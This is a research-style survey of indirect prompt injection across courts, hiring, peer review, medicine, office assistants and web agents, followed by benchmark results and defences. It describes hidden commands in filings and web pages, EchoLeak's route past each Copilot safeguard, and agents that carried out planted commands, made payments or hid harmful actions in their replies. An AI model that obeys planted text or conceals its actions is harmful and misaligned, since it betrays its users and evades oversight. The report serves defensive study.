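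Elliott said he had been auditing the court to find out whether software was reading his filings. He told Koebler that the text could do no harm, because nobody would discover it if the court used no AI, and it would reveal the AI if the court did use it. But an audit needs only a harmless signal, such as an odd word that a model would repeat, and Elliott's text asked for a result in his favour. The judge did not believe his explanation.

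The Connecticut courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, so the command had no effect on any ruling. In his decision of 6 August 2026, Judge Spader punished the attempt itself. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side addresses the judge without the other side's knowledge. According to *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), he presumed that the command was aimed at tools used by the court, its staff or opposing counsel. Hidden commands could therefore still harm an opponent whose lawyers use AI, even if the court does not.

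Spader did use AI for other parts of his work. Berman reports that Spader had Google's Gemini translate a foreign ruling and used the AI features of Westlaw, a legal database, to check his authorities.

Connecticut had adopted a rule on AI in June 2026, but it requires people to verify an AI tool's output and doesn't cover someone who corrupts its input. Spader relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. According to a second article on Mondaq, he found no American precedent that directly addressed the issue. The law firm Alston & Bird believes Elliott is the first litigant in the United States to be sanctioned for trying to manipulate a court's AI tool.

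The penalty was mild. Elliott may continue his case and use AI to prepare his documents, but he must file them on paper and in person. Paper filing works against this kind of attack because white text leaves no mark when printed.

### The Brazilian labour court

The foreign ruling that Spader had translated came from the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in Pará, Brazil. In May 2026 the court found a command in white text in a worker's statement of claim. According to an article published by OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's bar association, the claim was worth R$842,500.87 and concerned ordinary matters such as overtime and severance pay.

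Accounts differ on the command's target. Jones Walker describes it as an instruction to the court's own AI system to treat the filing lightly. Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) describes it as an instruction to any AI tool to prepare a superficial defence and not to challenge the supporting documents. Courts don't write defences, so this wording seems more likely to be aimed at AI tools used by the employer's lawyers. If so, the command had no effect, because the employer never answered the claim.

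Unlike the Connecticut court, the Brazilian labour court had an AI system. All Brazilian labour courts can use Galileu, a tool that helps judges and their staff draft rulings. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu with finding the passage, and Jones Walker adds that it stopped the passage before the model processed it. This is the clearest reported case of a screening step working in professional use, though one success doesn't show how many hidden commands the system misses.

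The court fined the two lawyers who had filed the claim 10% of its value, about R$84,000 or US$16,000, and referred them to the bar. Their client still won part of his claim, because the employer had defaulted.

Other Brazilian judicial bodies have since treated hidden commands as a practical risk. A technical note from TRT-7, a regional labour court, states that the threat is no longer hypothetical and lists attachments, file metadata, comments and images among the places where commands could be hidden. CIJMG (2026), a research centre of the Minas Gerais courts, classifies a hidden prompt as a deliberate form of procedural fraud.

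### A flaw in a legal research tool

In both court cases, the person who planted the content wanted a favourable reading. PromptArmor, the security company behind several of the spreadsheet demonstrations, showed in December 2025 that an attacker could also use a legal document to steal a lawyer's password. The attack targeted Vincent, the AI assistant of the legal research platform vLex, which Jones Walker says serves more than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments.

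PromptArmor hid text in a document and presented it as a quotation from a witness. When a user asked vLex's assistant, Vincent, for the document's direct quotations, its answer included the hidden text. That text contained the attacker's web address, and Vincent displayed the page at that address in its own window. The page covered the chat with a copy of the vLex login screen and sent anything the user typed there to the attacker.

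The user had asked the model to quote the passage, so even a model that refuses suspicious commands might have repeated it. The flaw was in the software around the model, which displayed the answer as a working web page instead of plain text. PromptArmor found that more complex attacks were also possible, including some that would send data out without the user clicking anything. vLex fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it, and Jones Walker does not mention any stolen passwords.

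### How many résumés contain hidden text?

Hiring has better data on how common hidden text is than the courts, where cases come to light one at a time. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 anonymised résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the research. About 83,000 came from a tool that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The rest came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to 2019.

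Their detector works in two stages. Simple rules pick out text that is very small, nearly the same colour as its background, or almost absent from the rendered page. A language model then classifies each passage as a deliberate attempt to manipulate screening or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03% of the total.

Some of these were false alarms, such as watermark fragments and decorative text. From manual checks, the researchers estimated the detector's precision at 86.1%. If that figure holds for the whole collection, then

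2,030 × 0.861 ≈ 1,748 résumés, and 1,748 / 196,682 ≈ 0.89%

The detector would have wrongly flagged about 282 applicants. An employer who rejected everyone it flagged would turn away roughly one innocent applicant for every six who had hidden something.

The researchers measured precision on 62,029 résumés from the matching tool, and it may differ for the older and more varied files. They call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound because the detector misses some cases, but that is too strong because the count also includes false alarms. In the 62,029 résumés, a slower second detector found 41 genuine cases that the first had missed. Adding these to the first detector's estimated true cases gives about 724, or 1.17%, still below the 1.28% that the first detector flagged.

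Both detectors could have missed other résumés with hidden content. The researchers checked 100 résumés that both had passed and found nothing hidden, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%, or around 1,800 more résumés in this group. About 1% is a reasonable estimate of the rate such detectors find, but the true rate could be higher.

In the two collections, 90.5% and 95.7% of the flagged résumés had only hidden professional content, most often lists of skills, and no commands. That implies that roughly 140 résumés contained a command, or about one in 1,400 of all résumés in the collections. The researchers count both commands and hidden professional content as prompt injection, although a hidden skill isn't a command and is false only if the applicant lacks it.

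Much of this practice also predates screening by language models. From 2019 to 2023, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in the applicant-tracking data contained hidden content, probably to influence software that searched for keywords. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the trick. The matching tool still received more of these résumés because it handled more applications.

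Filters that look for commands catch very little of the hidden text in résumés. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text, Meta's PromptGuard found five of the 100. A hidden list of programming languages looks like any other part of a résumé once a parser has extracted it.

### Does hidden text help an applicant?

Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions to compare with their detections, so their study shows attempts but not whether they worked. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested effects using invented applicants. They asked two models to rank ten résumés for an IT support job, then added one sentence to a résumé and measured how many places that résumé rose. The sentence either called the applicant exceptionally well qualified or told the model to rate the applicant above everyone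 else.

In one set of trials, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In another, half had ten years and half had five. The table gives the average number of places gained and, in brackets, how often the résumé rose at all.

| Applicant and added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal applicants, praise | 4.2 (86.2%) | 0.6 (7.4%) |
| Equal applicants, command | 4.1 (85.4%) | 2.4 (59.7%) |
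| Less experienced applicant, praise | 3.0 (41.0%) | 0.0 (6.8%) |
| Less experienced applicant, command | 6.5 (93.2%) | 2.6 (45.6%) |

Among ten equal applicants, the average starting place is 5.5, so a résumé that always finished first would gain 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the résumé gained nearly that much whether the sentence was praise or a command. The command mattered more when the applicant was less experienced than half of the competition, raising the résumé by 6.5 places. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often followed the command.

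Neither study shows whether invented qualifications work better than commands, because Baxi and colleagues deliberately added no new qualifications and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure success. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden skills may be more reliable, because many screening systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before matching keywords, and a stray command might be dropped in the process. This is plausible, but applicants may equally favour hidden skills out of habit from years of keyword searches.

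The advantage shrank as more applicants used the same trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal applicants, it almost disappeared when about 80% of the résumés contained the sentence. Only about 1% of real résumés were found to contain hidden text, so an applicant in a pool of ten who hides text would usually be the only one doing so, which is when the trick worked best.

These results come from one job description and two models, one of which, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. They show that one sentence can change a ranking, but they don't measure how often that gets an applicant an interview.

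### Manuscripts and their reviewers

Academic authors have a similar motive, because some reviewers paste manuscripts into a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) analysed 18 preprints found in July 2025 to contain concealed instructions. Some instructions demanded a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation. Nobody has shown that any of these instructions changed a decision on a paper.

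One author planned to withdraw the affected paper. Another defended the text as a honeypot, a trap to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. Elliott's claim to be auditing the court has the same weakness.

A hidden instruction is a real honeypot only if following it benefits nobody. The International Conference on Machine Learning used this kind of honeypot in 2026. In the manuscripts it sent to reviewers, it hid instructions for any AI model to include two phrases in its review. The phrases were chosen for each paper from a very large list, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. The organisers looked for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers connected with reviewers who had broken that agreement.

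This is unusually direct evidence that models in everyday professional use follow instructions hidden in PDFs. But adding a harmless phrase is a much easier request than reversing a judgement, so the same models might not have followed a command to praise a poor paper. The trap also catches only careless users, because a reviewer who knows about it can delete the phrases or give the model images of the pages.

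### Planted text in medical images

The best-known medical study is a demonstration, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). Clusmann and colleagues placed written instructions in medical images that were meant to make a model overlook a lesion. Some of the instructions were too faint or small for a person to notice easily. Across 594 attacks, all four models tested, which developers have since replaced, were susceptible: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core.

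The study involved no patients and tested models from 2024, so its success rates don't apply to current systems. The newer image attacks described earlier don't replicate the study, because DeepKeep's involved software projects and the chest X-ray attack didn't try to produce a plausible wrong diagnosis.

Unlike a court or an employer, a hospital produces most of the images its staff examine, so an attacker would usually need access to its network or to a file in transit between clinics. Letters and scans that patients bring from elsewhere are easier to tamper with. A single successful attack could do much more harm than a biased ranking, especially if no doctor looks at the image independently.

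### EchoLeak, step by step

Office assistants are easier to reach, because anyone who knows an employee's email address can send them text. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that showed the risk of this access.

The attacker first sent an employee an ordinary-looking email, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched the employee's mail and files for relevant passages. The attacker could make a match likely by writing a long email that touched on many subjects. The matching passage then entered Copilot's context alongside confidential material.

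The planted text contained instructions for the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the address of an image. When Copilot displayed its answer, the employee's browser automatically requested the image, which sent the information out, as the spreadsheet formulas did. The researchers found a way past each of Microsoft's several safeguards against this.

| Safeguard | How the attack passed it |
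|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for planted commands | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | The link used a less common Markdown notation that the filter did not recognise |
| A browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites | The image address pointed to an approved Microsoft service, which fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf |

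Each safeguard dealt with a real danger but depended on recognising a particular form of text or address. Once the email was in the context, nothing stopped the model from combining it with private files.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. The attack was demonstrated on a working product, but it is not known to have been used to steal data.

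### Planted commands on the open web

Agents that browse the web read pages written by people their users have no connection to. Google looked for planted commands in Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. It searched for phrases typical of such commands, had Gemini judge whether each passage fit the page's subject, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles and research papers about prompt injection.

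Many of the genuine commands were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted their business recommended above its competitors. One site included a command directing AI systems to a page that never finished loading. A few commands were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google judged the file-deletion command it examined unlikely to succeed.

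The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't report the number of pages, so the increase could represent a few sites or many. The scan also left out most social media and any page that didn't use the phrases on its list. A careful attacker would avoid those phrases, as the EchoLeak email did, so Google's finding of low sophistication partly reflects how it searched.

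In the same week in April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten live sites with text aimed at AI systems. On one page, a comment that browsers don't display gave detailed instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Another page's metadata directed agents to a donation link. Others contained instructions to provide a secret key, delete what appears to be a backup folder, or open a site's administration page.

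Sewani presents all ten as attacks, but several look more like jokes or protests by site owners. One asked for a poem about corn, and another told the model to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows". He also takes similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools, but people copying an example from a blog would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

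In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described a more deliberate operation in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. A site posed as documentation for a Python library, and its owner had filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error would find it. The owner used off-screen text and metadata intended for search engines to tell the agent that buying a $3 licence key would fix the error. Ten code repositories from the same account linked to similar sites.

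Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and ran it with 26 models in an isolated environment without real money. Four models (about 15%) paid, namely Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models. This share is weak evidence of how often an agent would pay in practice, because Zscaler reports one outcome for each model and a company could set a spending limit or require approval.

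A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text labeling it the official address. No model accepted the fake when it also had the real site to compare. Without the real address, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied.

Zscaler concludes that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The tests show that a real site could mislead some models, but no agent outside the tests is known to have paid. The cryptocurrency account named on the first site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested. Zscaler thinks the owner may have used the account for earlier schemes. The site also offered the fake licence to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

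### Who supplies the document, and what can the model do?

In its comparison of the legal cases, Jones Walker concludes that the outcome depends on whether anything inspects a document before the model reads it and on what the model's output can trigger. The same two factors explain much of the difference between professions. A third factor is whether the person who planted the text can be identified.

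| Setting | Who supplies the content | What the model may do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Parties and lawyers, under their own names | Summarise filings, help draft rulings | Attempts that courts punished |
| Law firms | Opponents, witnesses and clients | Quote documents and display the result | Demonstration on Vincent |
| Hiring | Applicants, under their own names | Rank or filter candidates | Attempts in about 1% of résumés; effects only in tests |
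| Peer review | Authors, whom the editors can identify | Draft a review | Attempts by authors; models followed the organisers' own hidden text |
| Medicine | Mostly the hospital, sometimes other clinics or patients | Describe a scan, support a diagnosis | Demonstration on models from 2024 |
| Office assistants | Anyone who can send an email | Search private files, display images and links | Demonstration by EchoLeak |
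| Web agents | Anyone who can publish a page | Run commands, make payments | Attempts on live sites; payments only in a test |

When litigants, job applicants and authors hide text in a file they submit, the text stays there as evidence against them. A later check can find it, and they can lose a case, a job offer or a publication. This may explain why the known attempts in these fields are mostly unsophisticated, since people who understood the risk and the technique would have more to lose.

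The absence of proven losses is weaker evidence that no harm has occurred in these fields than it is for payments. An applicant who misses the shortlist because of a manipulated ranking never learns why, and an editor may not know that a favourable review came from a model. A company eventually notices a missing payment in its accounts, although it might blame an ordinary mistake or fraud and never examine what its agent had read.

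Attackers are least accountable on email and the web, where AI agents also have the most capable tools. Someone who registers a cheap web address under a false name risks little, can target thousands of agents at once, and needs only a few of them to have permission to make payments or read private files.

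## How well do current models resist, and what do the scores mean?

The best current models rarely follow planted commands in some tests, but the same model can do much worse in another. In Anthropic's published results, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5% of single attempts on one benchmark and in 31.5% when the model controlled a web browser without extra safeguards. A score means little unless the reader knows who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the attackers had, where the planted text appeared and what counted as success.

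### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK government's AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios.

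In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent worked on a legitimate task, and the participant controlled one piece of content the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or part of a web page. For example, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant wrote the text of a marketing email in the same inbox. That text had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

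In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks. The concealment rule reflects the fact that most users read the final reply and not the long record of tool calls.

Because of the rule, the success rates also understate how often agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, so its published rate is 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of the harmful actions passed that check, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

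Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro and least often against Claude Opus 4.5. In the 37 scenarios of the main rounds, participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. The published rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but 8.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 4.8% against Kimi K2.

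Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that called tools through text, 3.13% against agents that worked from screenshots, and 2.51% against coding agents. This order did not hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was weaker with screenshots (1.1%) than with tools (0.6%), and 16.2% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it worked from screenshots. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents may have done better because their scenarios used records of real coding sessions, which resemble the material in safety training. If so, the coding agents' low rate partly reflects the test's design.

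### Do these rates overstate the danger?

The participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to trigger. An attacker emailing an invoice to a company would have to guess what tools its agent has. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their models, and it ran 10 of the 13 models without step-by-step reasoning.

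For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn (one request and the agent's response), but that claim is too strong. The rates average over every attempt, including clumsy ones by beginners, and they count an attack as failed if the user could notice the harm. A skilled attacker who doesn't care about concealment could succeed more often. The competition also excluded attacks that build up over several turns.

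The effect of reasoning is still unclear. When the researchers reused successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. But in the tool-poisoning tests described earlier, reasoning made Qwen3-8B much more vulnerable.

### Attacks that work on many models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5.

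Some attacks also worked across different tasks and models with almost no change. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The texts described the agent's work as a simulation and presented the attacker's commands as the simulation's controls.

Gray Swan published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model in the competition. A company that tested a closed model with only those attacks would probably get a reassuring score and learn very little about how well the model resists attacks.

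### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, as on Claude Opus 4.5, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. As the first section noted, real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

For a given average success rate, repeated attempts are less likely to produce a success if the weakness is concentrated in a few scenarios. If one attempt in ten succeeds in 5% of scenarios and none succeeds in the rest, the average rate is 0.5%, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario have only about a 5% chance of producing a success. If a company's agent is in the vulnerable 5%, however, at least one of 100 attempts against it will almost certainly succeed.

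Published results for Claude models show this kind of shortfall. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for strong attacks from an older Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for later models on a newer one, and VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. The last column of the table below shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

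| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula was fairly accurate for 10 or 15 attempts but gave much too high a figure for 100 or more. Even so, repeated attempts raised the rate from 4.7% to 63%.

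An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Participants in the competition read each agent's reply and revised their text before trying again. An outside attacker usually can't watch a company's agent at work, but can buy access to the same model and practise on it. Once the attacker has a text that works, the average success rate for all attempts no longer applies. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, and at least half worked again.

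### Results from the developers

The competition tested models from 2025. Many figures for newer models come from system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that developers publish with their models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, contains the results that Schneier on Security quotes. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. The most resistant model from another developer was Muse Spark, at 16.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, hardly better than GPT-5.5 at 20.8%.

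According to the Japanese news service TechFeed, Anthropic developed this benchmark with Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and the US. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tools and graphical interfaces. The outside partners make the comparison more credible than a purely internal test, and Claude models also did best in Gray Swan's public competition. But Anthropic helped build the test on which its own model came first. Gray Swan had also given developers the competition's successful attacks on their own models. If developers trained later models on them, scores would improve more on similar attacks than on new ones.

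TechFeed adds that the benchmark replaced Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 were both tested on the new benchmark, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between them measures progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 used the older benchmark, which had different attacks, so its 33.6% after 10 attempts can't be compared with Claude Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 to measure progress.

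Anthropic has also published results for different kinds of work, with and without additional safeguards around its models. The table combines the Claude Opus 4.6 figures with the Claude Opus 4.8 figures from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

| Model and work | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | – |
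| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browser | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |

An organisation looking only at the coding result would badly misjudge the risk of letting the same model operate a graphical interface. The browser result also shows how much the safeguards matter. A company that runs Claude in its own software can't assume those safeguards are in place, so its risk may be closer to the higher figure.

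Claude Opus 5 did better still in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. The headline overstates this result, because a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% is still plausible, even if the scenarios are typical of real use. Claude Opus 4.8 had already reached zero successful attacks in 129 browser environments with safeguards on and reasoning off.

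OpenAI has published less detailed results. According to VentureBeat, the system card for GPT-5.5 tested only attacks OpenAI already knew about, and only on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied GPT-6 Astra in September, states that the model is significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview gives no success rate, number of attempts or description of the attacks, so a buyer can't use the claim to compare GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5.

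### The same text in a different place

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if it tests adversarial text in only one channel. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, using AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel booking, Slack messaging and general office work. It pairs each user request with an attacker's goal, then checks the agent's tool calls and the state of the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker succeeded.

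The researchers tested each planted text in two positions, the result of a tool the attacker controlled and that tool's description, and changed nothing else. They did this with 13 models, which form 78 pairs. In 35 of those pairs, the model that was more resistant in one position was less resistant in the other.

Two unrelated rankings would order about half of the pairs differently, or 39. A model's rank on tool results was therefore a very weak predictor of its rank on tool descriptions. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool results and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% through results and 6.8% through descriptions.

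Most models had no large hidden weakness, however. Sakib and colleagues calculated how much the usual test, which uses only tool results, understates the higher of a model's two attack success rates. The median was 1.4 percentage points and the average was 9.1, mainly because of Gemini-3-Flash (65.8) and GPT-5.4 (29.4). These were the only two models with a success rate of 10% or less on tool results, so the usual test was most wrong about the models that appeared safest.

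The finding matters most to companies that connect agents to tools made by others. An attacker has to supply or alter a tool to plant text in its description, so a company that writes all its own tools can reasonably give more weight to the results for tool output. The study used one main type of planted text, and a different type might change how the results for tool descriptions and tool output compare.

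Sakib and colleagues could partly predict which position would be more dangerous for a model. They used results from three of AgentDojo's four settings to predict the result in the fourth, and were right in 76.9% of cases. With only 13 models, the plausible range for that figure is about 60% to 92%.

### Defences also depend on the channel

Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defences on three models in the banking setting. The first repeats the user's request after each tool result. The second, called spotlighting, puts markers around untrusted content. The third hides tools from the agent before it starts work.

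| Defence | Attacks through tool results | Attacks through descriptions | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Removing tools | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request helped against text planted in tool results but not in descriptions. Spotlighting made almost no difference in either position. Removing tools stopped every attack but cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by more than half. Judged by attack success rate alone, removing tools would look like the ideal defence. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that many measure safety without measuring whether the agent remains useful.

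### Agents that work in a terminal

Many coding and administration agents work by typing commands in a terminal. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark for such agents, with 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or organising files, and 56 attacks, such as copying a private key or adding an attacker's account. The researchers planted commands in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. They ran 19 models in isolated environments and recorded 26,220 attacked runs without defences.

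A language model acting as judge found that, on average, 19.6% of the attacks influenced what the agent did. Automatic checks for specific traces, such as an altered password file, gave a figure of 15.4%. The judge's figures ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues warn that Claude Sonnet 4.6's low figure isn't evidence of resistance, because many of its runs ended early when they reached a spending limit.

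GPT-5 followed planted commands in 26.3% of runs and still completed the user's task in 94.3%. It often treated the attacker's command as a necessary step and carried it out along with the requested work. Attacks could also disrupt the user's task even when they failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted commands in only 8.4% of attacks, but its task completion rate fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them.

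Claude Haiku 4.5's rate in the Gray Swan competition was 1.3%. The competition required concealment and counted every attempt by every participant, while *INFUSE* used prepared attacks, didn't require concealment and gave agents broad access to a computer. Because the tests differed in these ways, the difference between the model's two rates doesn't mean that it became weaker.

In a sample that deliberately included many disputed runs, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people agreed that the agent had followed the planted command. The true attack success rates may therefore be higher than the published ones.

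The software around the model also changed the results. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple agent program. They then repeated some of the successful attacks on the same models in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, where only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded. Some of the drop could be due to chance, since successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition often failed when the researchers repeated them. Even so, a model's score in one program is a poor estimate of its score in another.

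Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on five models, using a group of tasks on which attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to ignore planted commands reduced this to 14.3%. Marking untrusted content reduced it to 25.7%, although similar markers had almost no effect in AgentDojo. Two classifiers designed to detect unsafe chat messages left it at about 44%. The researchers did not rewrite the attacks to get around these defences, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

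### Which scores cover images and documents?

Most of this evidence concerns planted text, even where the agent could also see images.

| Test | Where the planted commands appeared |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition, tools and coding | Text in tool results, files and code comments |
| Gray Swan competition, computer use | Screenshots of web pages, in places such as sidebars and advertisements |
| Sakib and colleagues | Text in tool results and tool descriptions |
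| *INFUSE* | Text in files, file names, configuration files, archives and terminal output |
| Gray Swan benchmark for Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tool and graphical-interface scenarios |
| Anthropic's browser tests | Web pages |

The computer-use part of the competition is the most relevant to agents that work from screenshots, but it had only eight scenarios, and its attackers used written text rather than image perturbations. A good score there therefore doesn't show that a model will recognise an altered photograph. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as much more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor, yet Zhao and colleagues made Astra describe the wrong scene in 60% of their main tests.

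The scores also measure resistance to commands, so they don't cover false information in a document. Claude Opus 5 had the best result on Gray Swan's benchmark, 2.0%, but in ShiftMag's spreadsheet test it accepted a false exchange rate in white text and recommended the most expensive supplier. The 2.0% is therefore not the chance that the model will give a wrong recommendation to a buyer who uses it to compare price lists.

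## Can models and filters learn to ignore planted instructions?

Developers can make planted commands fail more often by marking untrusted text, training the model to rank its sources, or putting a filter in front of the model. These defences often work well against attacks written without them in mind, but most of the protection disappeared when researchers designed attacks for particular defences.

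### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes untrusted text before the model receives it, so that the text looks different from the operator's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions developed at Microsoft. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a chosen character, so the marking runs through the whole passage. Encoding rewrites the text in a standard code such as base64, which capable models can decode. In each case, the operator's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

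The researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents that contained variations of one attack, a command to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded at least half the time. A warning in the instructions barely helped, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0%. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding lowered them badly because the model made decoding mistakes, though GPT-4 handled encoded text much better.

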